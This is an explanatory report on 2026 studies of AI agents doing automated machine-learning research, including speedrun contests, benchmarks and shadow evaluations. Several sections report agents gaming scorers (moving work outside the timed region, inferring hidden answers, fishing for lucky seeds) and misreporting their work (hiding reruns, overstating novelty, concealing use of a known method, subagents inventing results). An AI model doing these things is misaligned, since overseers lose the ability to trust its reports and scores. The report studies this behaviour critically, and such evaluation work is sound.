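Two of the study's authors produced that human result by spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, which Anthropic describes as among the most promising available. The agents started with working versions of those methods and were also free to invent new ones. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The experiment shows that agents can find methods far better than well-tuned older ones, but it doesn't show how well nine researchers would have done with five days, the freedom to invent methods and unlimited use of the scorer.

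People also gave the agents some direction by starting each one with a different, loosely worded area to explore. In a comparison run without this guidance, the agents soon settled on the same few familiar approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

Wen and colleagues found that agents did better when they decided what to do next than when they followed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. They also argue against choosing ideas by score alone, as evolutionary search does. If a promising idea fails because one setting was wrong, a program that selects only by score may discard it, while an agent can read the training logs, correct the setting and try again. *AgentDiscover* (2026) also lets the agent direct the search and keeps only the scorer fixed.

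### Tuning and new ideas

A faster program may contain a new idea, or it may just have better settings. In April, METR (2026) tried to separate the two by classifying all 77 NanoGPT speedrun records set by then. Those records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over almost two years, a 31-fold speedup.

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Adjusting a setting or using a library in an obvious way | Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library |
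| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the amount of data per step in three phases |
| Deep | A novel idea, or an unexpected use of one from another area | A new way of giving the model information about pairs of neighbouring words |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon, an optimizer that large commercial models now use |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training 21 times as fast. Speedups multiply, so deep changes and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. METR also sorted the records by where the idea came from. Techniques imported from elsewhere account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations for 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6. So people, too, made most of their progress by applying what was already known. Inventions became more common as the easy imports ran out, appearing in only one of the first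 20 records but in a third of the later ones.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, always with a human partner. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. One of the agents, Station, did notice that the training code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR doesn't conclude that agents' work is shallower than people's, because four recent human records picked at random might look much the same. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts came before these successes, or how much the human partners contributed.

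For the July contest, METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of them, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 had tried about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. Its best contribution, which the maintainer singled out for praise, was a redesign of how the program loads data. GPT-5.5 found it by timing each step, much as a human engineer would.

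Pelleriti and colleagues saw the same preference in the systems they recorded. Adjusting numerical settings was by far the most common type of edit, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score. Around 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run.

Agents have also introduced ideas. Starting with smaller pictures was new to the public CIFAR competition, but competitors in a larger image-recognition contest had used the technique for years, so METR's scheme would probably class it as imported or adapted. One of the stranger weak-to-strong methods kept only the training examples whose labels fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar texts, and Wen and colleagues say that agents succeeded in several directions the researchers had expected to fail. AlphaEvolve's matrix procedure was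 new to everyone. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs, and it can't tell whether the speedrun leaves little room for one or the models have reached a limit.

### Lucky runs

A score can also rise by chance, without any discovery. A model's parameters start at random values, and the training examples arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and the same program gets a slightly different score with each seed.

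Suppose a change has no effect, and scores vary around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A single run is as likely to look worse as better. But if the agent runs the program ten times and reports the best result, the change will look more than about 1.5 points better half the time, and 1.54 points better on average. To get the first figure, let F(x) be the chance that one run lands less than x points above the true value. The chance that all ten do is F(x)^10, which equals one half when F(x) is about 0.933. For this bell curve, that happens at x ≈ 1.5.

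| Runs | Average apparent gain from a useless change, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

This can also happen when the agent tries each change only once. If it tries 100 different useless changes, the best will look about 2.5 points better, and the loop will keep it. Later changes are then compared with that inflated score. One that really adds one point will fall 1.5 points short on average, so the loop will probably reject it.

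This happened in METR's July contest. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two oldest models, improved during their runs, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs. Some of the weak-to-strong agents went further. They trained with many seeds, kept the model that happened to score highest, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

Running the winning program again with fresh seeds, ones that played no part in choosing it, gives an unbiased estimate of its average score. A precise estimate takes many runs, because the noise shrinks only with the square root of their number. If single runs have a standard deviation of one point, the average of eight runs has a standard deviation of 0.35, and reducing that to 0.1 takes 100 runs. METR did at least 40 runs of every program presented as an improvement, which is feasible when training takes a minute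 and a half.

Prime Intellect required an average over eight runs, with seeds that the agents couldn't change, and set the bar slightly beyond the target so that a recipe had only about one chance in a thousand of passing by luck. An agent that submitted 100 different recipes, all just short of the target, would still have roughly a 10% chance of getting one through. The instructions slightly overestimated the noise, and in 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured it instead of relying on that estimate. Those runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

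### Exploiting the scorer and wearing out the test

Rerunning a program with fresh seeds won't reveal that it exploits a flaw in the scorer, because it gets the same high score every time. In the CIFAR contest, Fable 5's measured improvement was 22%, but about two thirds of it disappeared when the evaluators removed the changes that affected the measurement and not the training. For example, the agent had moved some work outside the timed part of the program. In its notes, Fable 5 used the word "genuine" only for its real speedups, which suggests it could tell the difference. It often turned to the dubious changes after it had declared the work finished and the scaffold had automatically prompted it to keep going.

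Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tests difficult to cheat, but the agents found several ways to do it. On the mathematics problems, they used the fact that the most frequent answer was usually correct, so they could do well without learning anything from the weak model. They also worked out some of the hidden answers from their scores. The researchers had predicted none of these methods, and when they blocked one, the agents found others.

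*EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) stores the tests outside the agents' workspace, so agents can submit a solution and get a score back but can't read or alter the scoring program. The system set a record for packing 26 circles into a square, using $11 worth of model calls. It raised the total of the circles' radii from 2.635986 to 2.635999. The gain is very small, but it is real, since anyone can check the packing exactly.

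Hiding the scorer prevents tampering, but every score still reveals something about the test. An agent that submits thousands of solutions and keeps the best will gradually fit the test's questions, even without trying to cheat. Pelleriti and colleagues measured this effect on programming-contest problems that have a public test and a private one. Two of the four systems improved on the public test but did worse on the private one for at least 30% of the problems examined. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private test, while another system gained 1,606.

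Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions worked only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Such a strict limit would take away the frequent feedback that makes the search effective. With looser limits, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

A better safeguard is a final test that the agent has never been scored on. Wen and colleagues took two of the methods that agents had developed for chat replies and tried them on mathematics and programming, allowing changes to the settings but not to the method. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics, because it depended on the strong model already being fairly good at the task. Such tests need new data, which somebody has to collect and check, and they stop being useful once agents search against them.

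### Gains that vanish at larger scale

A method can pass all of these checks and still be useful only for small models. Most contests use small models because they are cheap to train. The NanoGPT model has 124 million parameters, while frontier models have more than 100 billion, according to METR.

Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's output on each example. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents used to develop them.

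Other results have carried over to larger models. The improvements that *autoresearch* found on a 12-layer model also worked on one with 24 layers, and so shortened the time needed to match GPT-2. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on agents that developed training methods to counter faults such as deception and flattery. The best method remained effective on a model 4.5 times as large, and it did better than ideas from experienced researchers. That increase is still modest compared with the difference in size between a contest model and a commercial one.

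Karpathy's *nanochat* builds in a transfer test by accepting only changes that work for models of every depth. Cost limits how often anyone can run such tests. At $3 per GPU-hour, a five-minute *autoresearch* experiment costs 25 cents and a full *nanochat* run about $48. Testing all of a night's 100 candidates at full size would cost $4,800, but testing the five that survived would cost $240. Larger models cost far more to test, because training a model ten times as large on ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much computation. Nobody can try a hundred candidates and keep the best at frontier scale, where, METR notes, the value of a new pretraining method may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on training.

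## What happens when agents must choose the method themselves

In the NanoGPT and CIFAR contests, agents improved a working program. A scientist more often starts with data and a question, and has to work out what kind of calculation would answer it. Three benchmarks from 2026 test this ability by keeping an automatic scorer but withholding some of the guidance people normally supply.

### Less guidance on the same project

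*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the same 60 projects several times, with different amounts of guidance. The projects come from 11 fields, including astronomy, chemistry, medicine and robotics. The data, required outputs and scoring stay the same, so a lower score should reflect the missing guidance.

In one project, the agent gets snapshots of a pattern that shifts across a surface and has to predict what the pattern will look like later. With full guidance, it receives the equation that governs the pattern and a recipe for solving it on a computer, including the formulas. With guidance only on the method, it is told what kinds of terms the equation contains and which families of solver can handle them. With no guidance on method, it gets only the data and the goal.

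Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold. The table shows some of the stronger ones and the average for all 18.

| Model (scaffold) | Full guidance | Method named | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra (Codex) | 71.78 | 49.57 | 51.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh (Codex) | 62.75 | 42.96 | 40.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 72.29 | 45.80 | 40.70 |
| GLM-5.3 (Claude Code) | 63.05 | 35.45 | 33.09 |
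| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 52.48 | 36.25 | 31.73 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh (Codex) | 57.57 | 35.28 | 29.29 |
| Kimi K3 (Claude Code) | 55.79 | 35.24 | 27.78 |
| Average of all 18 | 50.91 | 29.10 | 26.62 |

"Ultra" and "xhigh" are settings for how much reasoning the model does. Most scores are averages over three runs, but Opus 5 was run only once. The list doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so 51.60 was the best score in August 2026, not a current limit.

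Zhou and colleagues also tried to distract the agents, for example with notes suggesting the wrong kind of equation and chatter about sports. The distractions made no real difference, with an average of 26.99 compared with 26.62 without them.

### Where the points are lost

Without guidance on method, the average score falls from 50.91 to 26.62, a drop of 24.29 points. Removing the detailed procedure but still naming the method lowers the score to 29.10, which accounts for 21.81 points, or about 90% of the drop. Removing the method's name as well lowers it by another 2.48 points, or about 10% of the drop.

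Naming the method for agents restores only a tenth of the lost score in these 60 projects. It should restore most of it if choosing a method were the main difficulty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a method into a complete research procedure. Someone who knows which family of solver to use still has to choose the size of the time steps, write the code, notice when the solution goes wrong and decide whether to trust the answer. This complicates the common view that agents are good at carrying out plans but short of ideas, which Prime Intellect's early NanoGPT experiments seem to support because agents struggled to come up with anything new.

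The 90% figure probably overstates the importance of the procedure and understates the importance of choosing the method. In the pattern project, full guidance includes the equation. Finding it may be the most important scientific step, and an agent that knows only the method has to reconstruct it from hints. That agent's lower score therefore reflects the missing equation as well as the missing instructions. The agent also still has to make some choices, because the guidance lists three families of solver and adds that others might work.

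Subtraction also doesn't account for how the two abilities depend on each other, since choosing the right method earns few points for an agent that can't carry it out. Proportions do account for this. Removing the procedure leaves 57% of the score, and then removing the method leaves 91% of what remains. If agents could carry out any named method as well as they follow full instructions, and the 91% stayed the same, choosing the method themselves would lower their score by about 4.3 points instead of 2.5. That is still a small loss, but it suggests that choosing the method will matter more as agents get better at carrying methods out.

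Models also differ widely around this average. Having to choose the method accounts for 27% of Kimi K3's loss in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol on its ultra setting scored two points higher when it chose the method itself, although a gap that small could be chance. Agents also used more tokens when the method was named, 6.9 million per project compared with about 5.4 million when they chose it. This may be because an agent that chooses can pick a method it already knows how to carry out.

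ASI-Bench does not show whether agents can invent methods. Every project has a reproducible reference result, so at least one workable method already exists. The agent only needs to find a suitable one, and a shortage of new ideas would hardly affect its score.

### Improving one component

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing invention. In each of its 140 tasks, which span 12 areas of machine learning, the agent must improve one component, such as an optimizer or a training objective. The agent gets the code for at least three strong human-designed methods, including the best one the researchers could reproduce, so copying a known method is unlikely to win.

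The agent may edit only as much code as it would need to write any of those human methods. A parameter limit prevents it from winning with a bigger model. When Lyu and colleagues lifted that limit, some oversized submissions beat the best human methods.

An improvement must also hold in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. On each measure, the weakest human method scores 0 and the strongest scores 50. The score for a task is the geometric mean across its settings, which is lower when results are uneven. An agent that scores 50 in two settings and 2 in the third gets 17, while the ordinary average would be 34.

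The human benchmark averages 42.6, not 50, because different methods win in different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9, GPT-5.4 27.8, DeepSeek-V3.2 26.3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 23.2. Agents did beat the human methods in some areas, such as optimization and theory, where Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 and the human methods 41.3.

Each agent could test its work only three times before submitting it, so the low scores may partly reflect too few attempts. Lyu and colleagues checked this by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro many more attempts. It improved on the simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off, and on a harder one it never matched the best human method.

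### Tuning and inventing

Lyu and colleagues gave the agents two versions of the assignment, one asking for a new method and the other for the best possible tuning of an existing one. They report that agents find tuning easier than invention, but in their results this holds mainly for the weaker models. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well on both.

A model can keep tuning even when it is told to try something new, so equal scores don't show that these two models invent as well as they tune. Experts who examined the submissions found that Opus 4.6 tended to tune carefully rather than redesign. Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted bolder changes but rarely gave a hypothesis for them. Across all five models, the experts mostly saw recombinations of the human methods that the agents had been shown. New components were rare and usually came with no explanation of why they should help.

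In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that starting from complete implementations can limit an agent's creativity, and they cite an earlier benchmark in which agents fell back on adjusting settings. Their system, DiscoGen, can generate tasks in which the component the agent must develop starts out empty. They acknowledge that starting from nothing is sometimes too hard for agents, so a low score on such a task could be difficult to interpret.

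Giving agents more knowledge didn't help much either. Lyu and colleagues added web search, textbook theory and the reasoning from the papers behind the human methods. The gains were generally modest, and agents could match them just by running and revising their experiments.

Lyu and colleagues also tested how well agents plan research. In five pretraining tasks, agents normally had three full training runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In this experiment, they could use the computation from the first two runs as they liked, for example on short runs of a much smaller model. A good researcher would welcome this freedom, because small experiments can rule out bad ideas before a full run. Only GPT-5.4 did better with it, and it used little of the available computation. Opus 4.6 used a lot and did worse. This fits the ASI-Bench finding that agents lose much of their score between having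 an approach and carrying out the research.

Newer models score higher. In July, Kimi (2026) reported scores on MLS-Bench-Lite, a 30-task subset, of 49.9 for Claude Fable 5, 48.3 for its own Kimi K3, 46.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.8 for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores aren't comparable with the human score of 42.6, which covers all 140 tasks. *Auto-Research「终极大考」* (2026), an August article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that scores on the public leaderboard were rising but still far from the maximum. It also warned that a high total doesn't prove that a submission contains a new mechanism.

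### Replacing a published method

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents on tasks built from five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. The researchers removed the new method from each paper's code but kept the data, the older methods and the scoring program. An agent based on GPT-5 then had 12 hours and $10 of model use to beat the older methods, and it made three attempts at each paper.

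The agent beat the strongest older method in one of 15 runs. The five papers contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to another dataset or setting. On average, the agent produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

The agent's one success also beat the published solution on average, though it came out ahead on only one of the two versions of the main metric. The paper, a Spotlight at ICML 2025, concerns ways to explain which parts of a series of measurements led a model to its prediction. On one version of the metric, the agent scored 0.589 and the published method 0.463, a lead of 27%. On the other, the agent scored 0.525, which was 13% below the published method's 0.602 and also below the older method's 0.573. Averaged across the two versions, the agent's lead was about 7%.

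Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried telling the agent the main idea of the missing method, but it still didn't beat the older methods on any of the five papers. This suggests that the agent lacked more than ideas. On a task about scientific texts on materials, it reached 83% of the published score with the hint, up from 49% in its best run without it. In another case, the idea was to generate artificial experience for a learning system. The agent's plan described this correctly, but its generator never produced anything, and it scored 71, compared with about 4,100 for the published method.

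Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution is a bigger bottleneck than ideas. Their conclusion agrees with ASI-Bench, but they report only one hinted result per paper, and success varied widely from run to run.

### Occasional success and reliability

One success in 15 runs shows that an agent can do something, but is weak evidence of how often it will. If every run had the same chance of success, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. The best run can also be much better than a typical one. On a paper about learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run reached 80% accuracy, while its average over three runs was 31%.

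If a scorer can pick out the best run, occasional success may be enough, as it was on the kernel task in RE-Bench. Fifteen runs at $10 each cost $150 in model use, a small expense for a company looking for a better method.

Running the agent again helps less if it keeps proposing the same idea. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on the paper about forgetting and found that all of them used the same template under different names.

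Reliability matters even more in long projects. If a project has seven steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole project without an error only 48% of the time. If it can check each step and retry once after a failure, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it will complete 93% of projects. A retry helps only if the agent notices the failure. In one ResearchGym run, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 started a training job whose log soon stopped growing. The agent checked the log at least six times over the next eight hours.

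Garikaparthi and colleagues also ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex, with twice the time and money. With invalid submissions counted as zero, the agents averaged 24% and 62% of the published scores, respectively, and neither matched the published method on any paper. Both models are several versions old, and newer ones have improved quickly on other scored tests. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 workflows from scientists' own research, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10.5% and its successor, Opus 5, 30.0%. Producing a complete paper remains much harder. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) reports that none of 135 papers by nine frontier agents met all the conditions scientists had set.

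## Complete research projects carried out by agents alone

An agent with a scorer can always find out whether its last change helped. In a complete research project, the agent has to decide which ideas deserve more work, what evidence would settle the question and when the paper is good enough to submit. Few studies have tested agents on whole projects, partly because someone who knows the subject has to read each result closely.

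*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four early attempts at complete research projects with models from 2025, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Six agents each handled one stage of the work, from generating ideas to outlining the paper, while a coding agent ran the experiments and did the writing. Three projects failed. One of these was meant to combine two complicated methods of planning ahead in an unpredictable environment. When a training run hit its time limits after 1% of its steps, the coding agent switched to a simpler standard design, which no longer tested the idea.

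The fourth project produced a paper on why a particular method fails to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra credit AI with at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing. But people chose the four ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers they were based on, ended most of the failing experiments and toned down exaggerated claims in the draft. They also caught faulty output that the agent assigned to check results had missed. These contributions were a small share of the labour, but the paper might well have failed without them.

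### The shadow evaluations

In Trehan and Chopra's projects, the agents often couldn't build what they had planned. Kirgis and colleagues tested a stronger model in the summer of 2026 and found that it could do the engineering but still couldn't do the research.

In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and its authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training. The graders have spent months on the question, while an overworked conference reviewer may spend a few hours on a paper.

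Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about the personas of language models, or stable patterns of behaviour such as caution or cheerfulness. Fine-tuning a model to be more cheerful shifts its parameters in some direction. The question was whether researchers could use such directions as a kind of map to measure a persona, combine traits and control each trait separately.

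The other paper, from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto, concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples in its input. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but stays silent when the data change in a harmless way, such as when a hospital switches from pounds to kilograms. The method also had to use a distinctive feature of this type of model.

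Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. For each paper, the agent had $3,000 of model use, separate credits for GPUs, full internet access and five days. It could start subagents, which are copies of the model with their own assignments. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. During the runs, people fixed a bug in OpenClaw, added a sixth day and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no advice on the research.

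The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

An overall score of 1 is a strong reject, 2 is a reject, and 4 is the lowest score in favour of acceptance. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, gave it a 3 for originality because the approach seemed new, but he found the choice of experiments bizarre.

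Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance. Their median estimate was 30%, so the rejections were no great surprise. The agent's engineering was more surprising, because it didn't get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, although nearly all of the collaborators had expected it to. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, for example, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. It ran hundreds of experiments over the two projects, and its literature reviews impressed both graders.

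Both graders also said that the agent's early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas. Africa was interested in a finding about emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples behaves badly in unrelated situations. The agent found that training a model only on the style of those examples did not have this effect. Subagents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft.

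### Five ways the projects failed

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs. One was poor judgment about what counts as publishable research. In the Personas project, the agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured them mainly by counting characteristic words. A model fine-tuned on formal text will use more formal words, so a higher count is weak evidence of control over a persona. In the TabPFN project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The alarm the paper proposed instead scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

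The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The referee never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. In the Personas run, a comparison with a rival method on an equal training budget overturned the paper's main claim. In the final version, the agent conceded the point and described how the traits are arranged instead, and Africa wanted to know what anyone could do with that. He observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Both agents gave too much weight to the verdict of one outside reviewing tool, which was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts.

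A researcher with no new idea can still abandon an approach and start again, but the agents never abandoned a whole project and started over. In the TabPFN run, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on arguing that the alarm it had been looking for could not exist. It could have given the question to a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it rarely used subagents this way. The test may have contributed, since the agent had to submit a paper and could not simply report that it had failed.

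Small experiments made these early rejections more likely to discard good ideas. If a quick test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops any idea that fails one such test will lose 70% of its good ideas. The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so they rejected those first.

The agents also showed poor awareness of time and money. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods, but committed to the first after five hours, when it gave some encouraging results. It left almost two thirds of its model budget unspent, and the TabPFN agent left 59%, although both could check their remaining budgets at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after the referee had rejected its paper again.

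Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions as the days went by. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for exceeding the nine-page limit. Each agent had a $60 credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but one never used it.

The researchers disagree about the underlying cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into early conclusions. A scaffold that forces a fresh start might fix the lock-in but would probably do little for a lack of creativity. After the pilot runs, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 try to improve the scaffold, with limited success. It gave too much weight to a single run and changed rules throughout without addressing the main problems, which is similar to how the research agents behaved.

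### A second model, and the objections

OpenClaw might have limited Opus 4.8's performance, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped with time and money left, a second copy of the model reviewed the paper, and the scaffold gave the agent the review and had it continue working.

The experiments were again too small, and the paper made no new contribution. The agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It clearly improved on Opus 4.8 by finding and using a dataset with a real change in it, where Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

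According to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* report, outside experts thought that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold could solve some of the problems. The team replied that it was still improving the scaffold and running more tests. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay by two of the study's authors, similarly argued that budgeting time, calling in reviewers and deciding when to stop all depend on the scaffold as well as the model. The scores therefore measure the model and scaffold together, and a better scaffold could raise them without any change to the model.

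Two papers are also a small sample. If agents could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions, they would still fail on both of two randomly chosen questions a quarter of the time. The scores are more informative than this calculation suggests, because neither paper came close to acceptance. But both projects were empirical studies aimed at a top conference, and agents might do better on more incremental questions.

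The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have affected their judgments. Africa, for example, complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's own, in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a review. Still, his main objections do not depend on preferring his own approach. The referee subagent, which had seen neither of the original papers, also complained that the agent had picked the traits by hand. But its agreement with the graders doesn't prove that it can recognise good research, since it rejected every draft it saw.

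The agents had six days, whereas the original authors had months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the Opus 4.8 agents left so much of their budgets unused and the graders objected mainly to which experiments the agents chose, not how many they ran. They disclose that some of them are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely in the near future, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the experiments. They published the reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation, except for material from one paper that was still confidential. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

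### InnovationEval

Expert graders can explain what is wrong with a paper, but they can't easily say how far it is from a good one. InnovationEval, the Epoch AI test in which agents have to develop a better post-training technique, measures that gap by comparing the agents' gains with those of a hidden paper. Owen and Bye gave the task to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

The hidden paper was *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model learns from one number per attempt, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. SDPO gives a copy of the model the attempt together with feedback, such as an error message, and trains the original model towards the word choices to which the copy now assigns higher probability.

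*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) explains that the copy only re-scores the old answer, piece by piece, and doesn't write a new one. Suppose a program crashes because its fourth line divides by zero. A score of 0 counts against the whole program, but a copy that has seen the error message can give the fourth line in particular a low score.

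Owen and Bye expressed each agent's result as a share of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, much as RE-Bench does with its reference solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous assessment. If the baseline solved 50% of a set of problems and SDPO solved 60%, Sol's method would solve 53.5%. But Sol's method also made training much slower, and a slower method gets more computation over the same number of steps, so part of its gain may have come from the extra computation rather than the idea. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and excluded gains that fell outside the task, Sol's share dropped to 15%, or 51.5% in the example. Even this gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

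Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. This result may understate what Anthropic's models can do, because Kirgis and colleagues report that the company deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Fable 5 still led Prime Intellect's NanoGPT contest despite those limits.

### Misleading reports

Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

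The reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail, although those mechanisms contributed little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the agents had used in their reasoning. Few of the statements were directly false, so a reader could have checked each one and still believed that the agent had invented something useful.

Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the mix, a person has to check the work before relying on the results.

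### Ideas and execution

Newer models came out while Owen and Bye were finishing the study. These models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and appeared to remember its details, so Owen and Bye could use them to test whether knowing the idea was enough to succeed, but not whether AI would have come up with it. In a separate run, they also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
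|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Remembered from training | Highest score, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Remembered from training | Tried SDPO, gave it up and stayed below it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Text of the paper | Below SDPO |

GPT-6 Astra got the best result by partly rebuilding a method called SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name but never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. It then presented another change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score.

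Giving up on SDPO was a mistake, since the method was known to work. But an agent can't easily tell whether a bad result comes from a bad idea or a faulty implementation, and this is harder than usual with SDPO. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* reports that the method's gains grow with model size and that on weaker models it can do worse than GRPO, a standard alternative. A researcher who tried it first on a very small model might reasonably drop it.

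Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as coming up with them, remains a bottleneck. A result from ResearchGym also suggests this, since its agent failed to get past the older methods even with a hint about the missing one. The evidence from the models that remembered SDPO is weaker than it looks, because the assignment asked for a novel technique, which gave a model that recognised the answer some reason not to submit it unchanged. Published papers also leave out many of the small decisions that make a method work, so even an agent with the full text still has much to discover.

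The agents seem to have struggled with both ideas and execution. Without knowledge of SDPO, neither agent came up with anything comparable, and Owen and Bye describe borrowed methods in the logs rather than good ideas that the agents failed to build. Supplying an idea did not close the gap, which suggests that execution was also a problem.

### Comparing the two experiments

In both experiments, the agents managed complicated computing work over long periods with little help, but neither experiment produced a substantial new method. The methods that worked were mostly familiar. Nguyen judged that the TabPFN agent's alarm was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another, and Sol's gain in InnovationEval also seemed to come from earlier techniques.

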